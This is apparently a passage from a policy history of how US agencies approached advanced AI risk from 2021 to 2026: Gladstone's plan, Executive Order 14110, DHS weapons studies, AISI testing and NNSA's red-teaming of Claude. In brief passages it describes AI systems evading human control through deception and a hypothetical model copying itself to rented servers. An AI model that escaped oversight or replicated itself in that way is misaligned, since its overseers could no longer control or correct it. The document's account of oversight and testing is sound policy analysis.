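| AI Observatory | Follow advanced AI, assess threats and share the findings within the government | The executive branch |
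| AI Safety Task Force | Coordinate departments as they carry out and oversee interim safeguards | The executive branch |
| Frontier AI Systems Administration | Write rules and license the development and deployment of advanced AI | Congress |
| International AI Agency | Monitor and verify whether countries keep to agreed safeguards | The United States and other governments |
| AI Supply Chain Control Regime | Limit the spread of advanced AI technologies | The United States and its allies |

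The observatory would have given officials a reliable and current view of AI, addressing the ignorance the Harrises had met in their briefings. The task force would have addressed the referrals, because an official from any department who heard that a model was dangerous could have taken the matter to a body that already included the other departments. The report also proposed warning signs for AI incidents, contingency plans for different scenarios and training for officials, so that departments would not have to improvise their response.

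According to TIME, "An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI" proposed that a licensing agency set two thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. A company would have needed permission to train or deploy a model above the lower threshold, and training above the higher one would have been illegal. The agency could have raised the thresholds if evidence accumulated that leading models were safe, or lowered them if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities. The plan also urged the government to consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for violations. It asked Congress to establish civil and criminal liability for harm from AI, and to define emergency powers for incidents that moved too fast for ordinary procedure.

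These powers would have covered loss of control as well as weaponisation. A regulator that licenses training can refuse a licence to a developer that cannot show it will be able to control its system, even if nobody could use that system to build a weapon. Neither the observatory nor the task force could have done this without binding safeguards to apply.

Harris and colleagues wrote that the government could give some of the plan's functions to existing offices. ISN would have been a natural candidate for the diplomatic work, such as building an international consensus on the risks and limiting the spread of chips. Other offices would have had to take on most of the domestic work, which raised again the question the brothers had been asking since 2021.

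### Criticism of the report

Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold. Existing policy used such thresholds to decide which developers faced more scrutiny, and he did not expect that to change without an outside shock. He sympathised with the concern about published weights but asked whether developers would simply move to Europe. That is a fair objection to a purely American ban, and presumably one reason the report also proposed international agreements. Those agreements would have taken longer to put in place than the domestic measures they were meant to protect.

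Other critics thought the evidence was too weak for such a drastic plan. In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg objected that much of the case rested on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at most tasks. The report had acknowledged that there was no direct evidence about whether such a system would behave dangerously or safely. It relied on theoretical arguments and experiments with weaker systems, an approach it admitted had significant limitations. It also noted that AI companies might have reasons to exaggerate how soon they would build such a system.

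How much evidence the government needs depends on what it intends to do. A bureau deciding whether to monitor a risk only needs to find it plausible, and theory and early experiments can be enough for that. Congress would reasonably want stronger evidence before making it a crime to train a model. The report covered both decisions, so critics of the ban could easily dismiss the case for monitoring too.

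The report's most quotable numbers were also its weakest. The firm had asked technical staff at leading laboratories for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Egan reports that the answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and that the firm warned they were informal and probably biased. According to Krietzberg, one of the Harrises later said that only five to ten people had answered, and that the highest figure was something of an outlier. No such incident occurred in 2024, but this is little evidence for or against the estimates, since even the highest implied that an incident was unlikely.

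David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he saw a lot of hype in the report and doubted that general intelligence was near. He still thought its five groups of proposals contained good ideas, particularly on supply chain security, but he also wanted the government to deal with existing harms, such as deepfakes and biased algorithms.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who largely shared the fears expressed in the report, also criticised it. He thought it might persuade people new to the subject, especially because the government had paid for it, but would not convince an informed sceptic. He found the thresholds too low and suggested seeking agreement on the structure of regulation while bargaining over the numbers. He also pointed out that the report's account of loss of control dealt with systems whose goals turn out wrong, but left out the possibility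 that competition could lead companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI even if every system did what its owner wanted.

Someone writing for the report's team replied that the thresholds were only examples and the text said so in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that readers would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. He was probably right, because readers who want to know how strict a licensing system would be will look at the only figures available.

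### The political action committee

Mark Beall, the report's third author, had recently left Gladstone. On the day Gladstone published the report, he and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant, launched a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate that spending with candidates. The group aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation through Congress by the end of 2024.

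VentureBeat's reporter found it strange that a campaign group appeared on the same day as an apparently non-political report. Jeremie Harris replied that Beall ran the committee independently and that Gladstone had not helped choose the date. He said the State Department had wanted a neutral source of technical analysis, and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with an interest in the outcome. Beall connected the two more readily, praising the report and adding, "now, the real work begins", by which he meant getting a first law passed.

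Nothing in the reporting suggests that the committee influenced the report's conclusions, and an author may sincerely believe in a recommendation and then campaign for it. But Beall must have known when the report would come out, and the timing made it easier for opponents to call the document lobbying at public expense. Gladstone also planned to promote its recommendations after publication. The brothers told VentureBeat that their next big push would be to brief policymakers, focusing on action by Congress and the executive branch that fit their plan. A firm that advises the government on a problem and also sells briefings about it has a commercial interest in the government taking the problem seriously. Its advice may still be right, but the government has good reason to get advice from someone else as well.

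### The advisory board's report

In October 2022, the month of ISN's tender, the State Department asked its International Security Advisory Board to study how AI and related technologies would affect arms control, nonproliferation and the verification of agreements. The board's chair, Edwin Dorn, signed the covering letter on 31 October 2023, and the department released the 68-page report on 16 November, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023).

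The board saw more benefits in AI than Gladstone did. It thought AI could pick out subtle early signs that a country was starting a nuclear weapons programme or turning a civilian one to military use, and it advised the department to work with the intelligence agencies on early detection and deterrence. The board was more worried about chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that AI would probably make them easier to develop, although it was unsure how soon. Two years after the Harrises began their briefings, the board reported that the government still had no consensus on how to approach the combination of AI and biotechnology, the AI risk closest to the departments' existing work.

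It made modest recommendations on this point, including that the department build closer partnerships with biotechnology companies and work with allies on a shared understanding of how people might misuse the technology. It also noted gaps in export controls, since a foreign buyer who could not import advanced chips could still rent computing power through the cloud. The department could begin much of this work without a new agency or law. The board had little reason to take up loss of control because its assignment was about weapons and treaties.

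The board also had a different standing from a contractor. According to an earlier State Department charter, it existed under a statute and was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which regulates how outside committees advise the government. The board reported to the Secretary of State through the under secretary for arms control, who appointed its members. It could have up to thirty members, with varied backgrounds and points of view, and all had to hold a Top Secret clearance. They served as government employees, most of them presumably part-time. A department official approved every meeting and agenda, and the public could attend sessions on unclassified matters and inspect unclassified records.

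Gladstone had a contract with one bureau, no regular route to the secretary and no duty to balance its membership, but it was freer to choose whom to interview, recommend a ban that no department would have endorsed, and promote its conclusions in the press. The board's procedures made its advice harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few enthusiasts, but probably also more cautious, because the under secretary chose the members and could decline to reappoint them.

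The earlier charter put the board's operating costs at no more than $287,000 a year, slightly more than Gladstone received for its whole contract, plus the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It described the board's duties as "advisory only". Neither report obliged the department to do anything or made any office responsible for AI.

However, the board's own remit had changed by then. The earlier charter listed arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation, international security and related public diplomacy. When the U.S. Department of State (2023) renewed the board for another two years that June, its notice also included the national security aspects of emerging technologies. It is easier to add a subject to an advisory board's charter than to a bureau's mandate, because the board has no operations to reorganise and no other department loses authority.

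### What ISN did next

ISN did start to spend money on AI, whatever it decided about its list of monitored risks. The U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* announced $2 million from the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, eight times the value of Gladstone's contract, for projects to protect AI research around the world from physical and computer intrusion. Applications were due by 31 May 2024. Security at AI laboratories had been one of Gladstone's main concerns, although the bureau may have reached the same conclusion independently.

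In a second notice, the U.S. Department of State invited applicants to the same fund to look for weaknesses in AI models that work with molecules, and for ways to prevent people from using those models to make weapons of mass destruction. The grants would pay for technical assessments, research and work with foreign experts. ISN already made grants to outside organisations, and both notices extended this practice to AI, which they treated as a technology that others might steal or misuse.

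## The 2023 executive order and Homeland Security's report on AI and weapons

Gladstone reached the government through one bureau of the State Department. Other advisers went directly to the White House with a narrower warning about AI and biological weapons, and in October 2023 President Biden included that subject in an executive order on AI.

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, gave the best-known of these briefings. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

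The box was good evidence against the weapons specialists' view that a digital technology would matter little to the physical side of a weapons programme. It was weaker evidence about terrorists, because Casagrande knew how to judge such a recipe, and his demonstration could not show whether someone without his training could turn the ingredients into a working virus. But the demonstration concerned a weapon that several departments already had a duty to prevent, so officials who found it convincing could send the work to those departments.

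### RAND and the dispute over funding

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the government, contributed to the order. A letter to RAND from the Senate Commerce Committee cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the provisions on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson called this work initial recommendations for some provisions. The two descriptions are compatible, since a recommendation can take the form of a draft that officials then adopt. According to the letter, the order contains all six policies that a senior RAND official had recommended in testimony to Congress.

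RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He presumably knew which officials to approach and what kind of text they could use, an advantage the Harrises lacked. He fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs because RAND had proposals ready when the White House decided to write an order.

The dispute was mostly about money. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In the month Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy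 gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Matheny divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for research meant to inform policymakers.

Some of the advisers worked inside the government. While at the White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, funded the salaries of fellows whom a group called Horizon placed in federal departments and in Congress. One fellow went from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing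 system for AI.

Senator Ted Cruz wrote to several agencies in 2024 that borrowed staff might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He argued that large AI companies were using these staff to advance an anti-competitive agenda from within the administration. According to the conservative site Liberty Nation, an AI researcher complained to Politico that RAND had proposed key provisions itself instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities, and called this an "influence operation".

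Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's spokesperson as saying that the organisation exists to research important topics and share its work. The Washington Examiner, whose documents helped the critics, conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

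The anti-competitive charge is weak against the order's main rule for companies. The rule covered only very large models, so it burdened companies like Anthropic and left small developers alone, and it required the companies it covered to report rather than to get a licence. The complaint about priorities is more persuasive. A donor who pays for many experts on one risk makes officials more likely to hear about that risk, even if every expert is sincere. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* remarked that readers might be surprised to find so much biosecurity in an order on AI. Biology was a reasonable priority, but publishing RAND's drafts would have helped outsiders see how the White House chose it.

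### How the order divided the work

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it consists of instructions for named officials to finish specific tasks within a set number of days. The table counts those days from the signing.

| Task | Assigned to | With | Deadline | Power it rested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study AI's effect on CBRN threats and report to the president | Secretary of Homeland Security | Energy; the White House science office | 27 April 2024 | No specific law named |
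| Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Secretary of Defense | The national security adviser; the White House science office | Contract by 27 February 2024 | Ordinary power to sign contracts |
| Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | The White House science office | State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Health, Energy, Homeland Security, the director of national intelligence | 27 April 2024 | Conditions on federal research money |
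| Test how well the screening works | Secretary of Homeland Security | Other agencies he chose | 180 days after the framework, with annual reports afterwards | No specific law named |
| Plan and build tools to evaluate AI models for weapons and infrastructure threats | Secretary of Energy | Other departments responsible for infrastructure | 26 July 2024 | Existing law and available funds |
| Make developers of the largest models report on them | Secretary of Commerce | State, Defense, Energy and the director of national intelligence, on the thresholds | 28 January 2024 | Defense Production Act |
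| Propose a rule that cloud companies report foreign customers training large models | Secretary of Commerce | No one named | 28 January 2024 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Coordinate federal AI policy through a White House AI Council | The president's deputy chief of staff for policy | 28 other named officials | At once | The president's control of his own staff |

Most of these tasks gave an office authority to study or coordinate. The Department of Energy's task was closer to testing, since it had to develop tools to assess whether a model's answers might help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. But it was only to consult the companies, and the task gave it no power to demand a model from them.

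The DNA provision shows how a president can press private companies without a new law. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus. The order told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to create a framework encouraging these companies to check both the sequence and the customer. It told agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy only from companies that followed the framework. This would have put pressure on any supplier that wanted federally funded customers, but a privately funded buyer could still have used a supplier that did no screening.

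Commerce received the strongest power over AI developers. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed Commerce to make companies report their plans for training a "dual-use foundation model", who held its weights, how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. The order defined such a model as a system trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health.

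That definition would have been hard to apply to a model no one had tested, so the order set temporary thresholds based on computing power until Commerce could write its own. A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with fast enough internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would pass the general threshold in between eleven and twelve days and the biological threshold in about seventeen minutes. Real clusters run slower than their theoretical maximum, so both would take longer.

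A company above these thresholds had to tell Commerce what it was doing, but could then train and release the model. The comparable thresholds in Gladstone's plan would have required a licence or banned the training.

The AI Council resembled the interagency task force that Gladstone later proposed, and the secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security had seats. The council could coordinate these departments and form subgroups, but the order preserved each department's legal authority. Freeman and Rossi recommend a similar arrangement for shared responsibilities. The council had many members, including some from departments such as Agriculture and Veterans Affairs, so it probably left most weapons questions to a smaller group.

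Biden assigned the State Department to lead AI diplomacy outside military and intelligence matters. He did not name it as a partner in the CBRN study, although its ISN bureau was already paying Gladstone to examine some of the same dangers. Homeland Security could consult ISN anyway. The order did not mention ISN in these assignments, so the bureau still had to decide for itself whether AI belonged on its list of monitored risks.

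### Where loss of control appeared

The order's safety provisions dealt with loss-of-control risk in two places, but neither made it any department's main task. The definition of a dual-use foundation model gave three examples of serious risk: a model that helps non-experts make CBRN weapons, one that enables powerful cyber attacks, and one that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

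The other mention of loss of control was in Commerce's reporting rule. Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance on safety testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", but they did not have to run such tests. Once the guidance existed, they would have to report the results of tests based on it, so whether the reports still covered loss of control would depend on what the institute included.

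Suppose the engineers whose model copied itself to rented servers had called in early 2024. If the model was large enough, Commerce could have required the company to report its test results and describe its safety measures, which no department had clear authority even to ask for in 2021. But the reporting rule did not let Commerce order the company to shut the model down, and nobody was responsible for finding out why it had escaped.

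The order assigned one study of AI and weapons to Homeland Security and another to the National Academies through the Defense Department. It assigned no equivalent study of AI systems that resist their operators. One likely reason is that the weapons studies had obvious homes in offices with experts and existing programmes, whereas a study of loss of control would have needed a new office, or an existing one willing to learn an unfamiliar subject.

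A year after the signing, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had finished on schedule every action due by then, more than a hundred in all. This is the administration's own count, and many of the actions were reports, plans and guidelines. The count does not measure how much the work reduced the risks, but it suggests that a president who names an official and a date can get departments to work on a new subject quickly, which the earlier briefings had failed to do.

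### CWMD takes on the study

Biden assigned the study of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats to the Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, who passed it to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). Mary Ellen Callahan had run CWMD since August 2023, having come from Disney, where she was a lawyer working on privacy and cybersecurity. In March 2024, she described the study to a House subcommittee as "supporting the Secretary's mandate" (Callahan 2024, *Securing our Nation from WMDs*).

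Under the 2018 act, CWMD was due to close in December 2023, less than two months after the order. Congress kept the office open, but the uncertainty led people to leave. Callahan testified that 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the staff, left between October and February, twelve of them in December. The office lost more than three hundred years of combined experience while it was writing its first major study of AI.

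Callahan later told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the report demonstrated CWMD's "value proposition". This complicates Wilson's theory that agencies avoid unfamiliar tasks. An office that Congress may close has a reason to take up a subject the president cares about, even if a more secure office might prefer to stick to its core mission. CWMD also had little choice once Mayorkas gave it the job, and AI-assisted weapons were close enough to its mission that it could do the work without becoming a different kind of office.

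Callahan said her staff spoke with every major developer of large language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. Energy Department officials and firms that evaluate models also took part, according to FedScoop. CWMD then repeatedly shared its findings with other departments. These consultations were broader than the order required, but they depended on companies' willingness to talk.

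CWMD concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI was further along in those fields and that some models had already learned from public chemical and biological data. Although the order assigned the weapons study to Homeland Security, the Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

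The Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced on Monday, 29 April, that it had submitted the report to the president. The 180-day deadline was Saturday, 27 April. At first the public saw only a fact sheet. MeriTalk dates the release of the full 24-page report to 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) dates it to Monday, 24 June. FedScoop reported that the president's advisers had recommended publishing it.

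### What CWMD found

CWMD concluded that AI would make it easier for people to plan and carry out CBRN attacks, but in July 2024 Callahan said that it had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. That March, she had testified that public models already helped researchers think up new agents and design and troubleshoot experiments. Both statements can be true only if the hard part lies outside this work, and Callahan told Nover that physically making a weapon was still difficult and that there were many steps between an idea and an attack. Casagrande's test tubes represented some of the early steps.

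All the leading developers had promised the White House in 2023 to work on safety and to pay attention to high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Callahan said some had hired chemists and biologists to do so, while others relied on their ordinary safety staff and some asked the government to examine their models. A company with no biologist may not recognise a dangerous answer from its model. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that CWMD treated the differences in how companies checked their models, and their "inconsistent access" to weapons experts, as a source of risk.

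According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), CWMD also warned that known limits in biological and chemical security rules, combined with growing use of AI, could make deliberate and accidental harm more likely. It was particularly concerned about cloud laboratories, where customers run experiments remotely, because someone could use them to develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention. No single law governed AI research, and responsibility for related matters was spread across many agencies.

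Callahan saw this spread as both a strength and a weakness. Export controls, privacy law, criminal law and reviews of foreign investment each gave some agency a way to act, but there was no common approach. An office in Homeland Security was studying how AI might worsen chemical threats, but the department's security rules for chemical plants, one of its main tools against ordinary chemical threats, had recently lapsed. Callahan told Nover that having them back "would be great".

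### Guidance and safe harbours

The order had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing AI models, including requirements for safety evaluations. CWMD mostly proposed guidance and standards. It wanted the government to write questions for testing language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It also proposed a standard framework for outside testers to examine models before release and for reporting hazards discovered after release. Testers who passed background checks or held security clearances would receive training on specific weapons materials.

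Other proposals concerned the data and equipment used to turn an AI's answer into a weapon. CWMD suggested criteria for keeping some information, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases on which AI could train. Suppliers of high-risk tools would check their customers, and laboratories would consider appointing an official to monitor the step where a digital design becomes a physical product. Callahan called this approach "pathway defeat", meaning that the government would try to stop an attacker at any of several stages. The approach is sensible for weapons because an attacker has to complete every stage, so blocking one is enough.

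It is less clear how well the data proposal would work for models with public weights. Callahan said open models had not been the report's focus and that she cared more about what a model had learned than about how its developer released it. If a model never learns dangerous biology, publishing it does less harm. But a user with access to the missing data could later train the model on it, which is the problem Edouard Harris had raised. To prevent this, data controls would have to cover attackers as well as developers.

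The proposal on safe harbours, meaning protection from punishment for people who report a problem, was meant to alert the government to dangers sooner. Callahan imagined that a laboratory worker or equipment seller who noticed something suspicious, or a researcher who accidentally created a new threat with AI, might keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit or prosecution. A safe harbour would reduce that fear, although she acknowledged that protecting people from civil or criminal action might require regulation. CWMD could recommend a safe harbour but could not promise one on behalf of prosecutors.

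CWMD advised the government not to attack private models itself to find weaknesses. Callahan wanted to give companies benchmarks and guidelines for their own tests, and expected the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to distribute them. Federal weapons experts would help the institute turn sensitive knowledge into unclassified tools that did not explain how to make a weapon. Under this plan, the institute would deal with the companies, and CWMD would be one of its sources of expertise.

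She supported the plan with a comparison from her earlier career. In the early 2000s, internet advertisers had promised to regulate themselves, but each company interpreted the promises differently and the result was a "race to the bottom". She thought clear federal standards would prevent the same thing from happening with AI. By her own account, though, the advertising scheme had also lacked real enforcement. CWMD's proposals included none either, so companies that found the new standards expensive could have ignored them just as easily.

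Callahan answered that regulation is slow and existing laws should come first. She told Nover that her office was not asking for new authorities "in the first instance" but might do so if it found gaps. She also suggested that a company could face civil penalties for breaking its voluntary commitments, presumably because a regulator might treat breaking a public promise as deception. CWMD could not impose such penalties itself, so another agency would have had to bring the case.

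### What remained after the order

The order extended Homeland Security's work on CBRN threats to include AI by assigning the department a study. The law already required CWMD to write strategy on the development and use of these weapons, so it could have examined AI without a presidential instruction. The instruction made the subject a priority, set a deadline and directed the findings to the White House, but it did not give CWMD the power to inspect a model, require a company to answer its questions or make another department adopt its recommendations.

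According to Defense One, a department spokesperson said that CWMD would look for ways to carry out the recommendations through existing interagency groups and would add AI to its own threat assessments, planning and purchases. Working through those groups required other departments to cooperate, while the office could make the internal changes itself. CDO Magazine also mentions a proposal to share information through the AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee that the order required Homeland Security to set up.

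President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records. But he renewed the DNA provision's condition on federal research money in a later order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a further national policy under which recipients of that money may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A new administration can keep such a measure more easily because it works through grants the government already controls and does not depend on the president's views on regulating AI.

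Responsibility for monitoring AI and biology also returned to the White House. In July 2026, Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office would convene agencies to do this work. It was uncertain whether the office could do so. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House team coordinating agencies on biological threats had shrunk rapidly after Trump's return, and that at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity.

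## Who tests AI models for national security risks, 2023 to 2026

Homeland Security's weapons office had expected AI companies to test their own models, with guidance from a new institute in the Commerce Department and help from federal weapons experts. No one could do this testing alone. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester must recognise a correct answer, but much of the relevant knowledge is classified and few people at AI companies are allowed to see it. The government's weapons laboratories had the experts but not the unreleased models, and they probably had little practice at getting information out of language models.

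Companies and laboratories also had good reasons not to share what the other lacked. A model's weights are among a company's most valuable property, and putting a copy on someone else's computers increases the risk of theft. A laboratory that sent a company its best test questions would reveal some of its secrets, because a precise question about weapon design shows which details matter. Testing therefore needed several offices, including one to arrange access to the models.

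### An institute inside a standards agency

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The department placed AISI in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901. NIST keeps official US time and has shaped US data encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It takes measurements and publishes standards, which companies usually follow because they are useful or because a customer or another agency requires them.

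NIST was a sensible place to measure what models can do, because a company that would hesitate to show an unfinished model to a regulator might show it to a laboratory that cannot fine it. The reporting rule in the 2023 executive order did not entitle NIST's AI Safety Institute to run its own tests, so the institute needed developers' consent. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements to give it access to their models.

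NIST also set up a consortium to advise on measurement standards. It began in 2024 with about 200 companies, universities and other organisations, and grew to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to know whether it contributed much to testing.

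### The memorandum of October 2024

The 2023 order had asked for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers subjects from visas for engineers to how the military buys AI, and one part divides up the testing of companies' models. The deadlines given below are counted from the date of signing.

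| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | NNSA | Ability to test by 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April |
| Cyber attack | AISI | National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center | NSA's ability to test by 21 February 2025; AISI's first tests by 22 April |
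| Chemical and biological | AISI | No lead tester; Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to write a plan | AISI's first tests by 22 April 2025; plan by 22 May; a pilot project at Energy by 21 July |
| System autonomy | AISI | No one named | AISI's first tests by 22 April 2025 |

AISI became the "primary United States Government point of contact" for developers on voluntary testing. It had until 22 April 2025 to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Other agencies had to send AISI the results of their own safety tests within 30 days of finishing, subject to secrecy rules. If any agency found that someone could use a model to seriously harm the public, AISI would normally tell the developer.

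The Energy Department kept the job of testing models for nuclear risks partly because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. A model that produced such information would therefore create a legal problem as well as a security one. The memorandum required the department to recommend any steps needed to prevent a disclosure, to create the technical and legal means of moving a company's model into a secure facility quickly, and to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Testers would examine models as they received them and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more dangerous.

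Responsibility for classified chemical and biological tests was much less settled. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had to agree on a plan for them, including how to show that the tests were not weapons work. The United States has promised by treaty not to develop biological weapons, and a foreign government may see a test of whether a model can design a pathogen as an attempt to design one. Homeland Security would supply expertise on threats and help interpret the results, as its weapons office had done for its report to the president, but it would not run the tests.

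The memorandum did more about loss-of-control risk than the 2023 order had. AISI now had to test for "system autonomy", and its first tests had to cover whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models. If the engineers whose model copied itself to rented servers had sought help in late 2024, they could have called AISI, which could have offered to test the model and suggested safeguards but could not have ordered anyone to shut it down.

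AISI's role was still narrower for this risk than for weapons. No security agency had to develop classified tests of autonomy, so AISI had no expert partner comparable to NNSA or the NSA. AISI also had to write guidance for developers, but the listed topics included biological and chemical weapons, cyber operations, harassment and impersonation, and not systems that resist their operators. The provision on warning developers covered models that could be "used to harm public safety", which implies a user. AISI could have read its task more broadly, since most of these lists were open-ended.

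The tests depended almost entirely on developers' cooperation. The memorandum called them voluntary and made AISI's first tests "subject to private sector cooperation". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the memorandum as progress but urged the government to move to compulsory requirements, whatever the result of the coming election. The election was twelve days after the signing, and every deadline in the table fell after the next president took office.

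### The testing task force

On 20 November 2024, AISI announced an interagency group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
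- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health

AISI chaired the group. Its members would work together to develop testing methods, assess national security risks and red-team models, which means trying to make them misbehave. NIST's list of subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Loss of control was not on the list, although the list ended with "and more".

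The State Department was not an initial member of the task force, even though its nonproliferation bureau had commissioned Gladstone's report and was by then funding AI security projects. It may have been absent because the task force was for agencies with laboratories or technical staff who could test a model.

Through TRAINS, a biologist at a national laboratory could help examine a model without the laboratory negotiating its own agreement with the developer. NIST reports that the group had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. But the group does not appear to have published any evaluations or benchmarks under its name, and most of what is known about its work comes from brief statements by NIST. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the subject is weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the members do joint assessments or mostly exchange information.

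### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented case of this kind of cooperation began in April 2024, before the memorandum. NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, started red-teaming Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA wanted to know whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as weapons development. Anthropic moved the model into a top secret computing environment, and believed it was the first developer to do this with a frontier model. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer version.

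This arrangement let weapons experts ask classified questions without showing them to the company, but it also limited what the public could learn. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process but gives no results from the red-teaming, presumably because they are secret. So there is no public answer to the original question of how much information Claude had about making a nuclear weapon.

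After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic turned to detecting dangerous conversations. NNSA listed signs that a user might be working on a weapon rather than, for example, studying reactors or nuclear medicine. It wrote the list so that it could show it to Anthropic's staff without breaching secrecy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

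NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier. NNSA could not reveal everything it knew, and Anthropic did not want to give a government agency its users' conversations, so they used invented ones. Anthropic generated test prompts from NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

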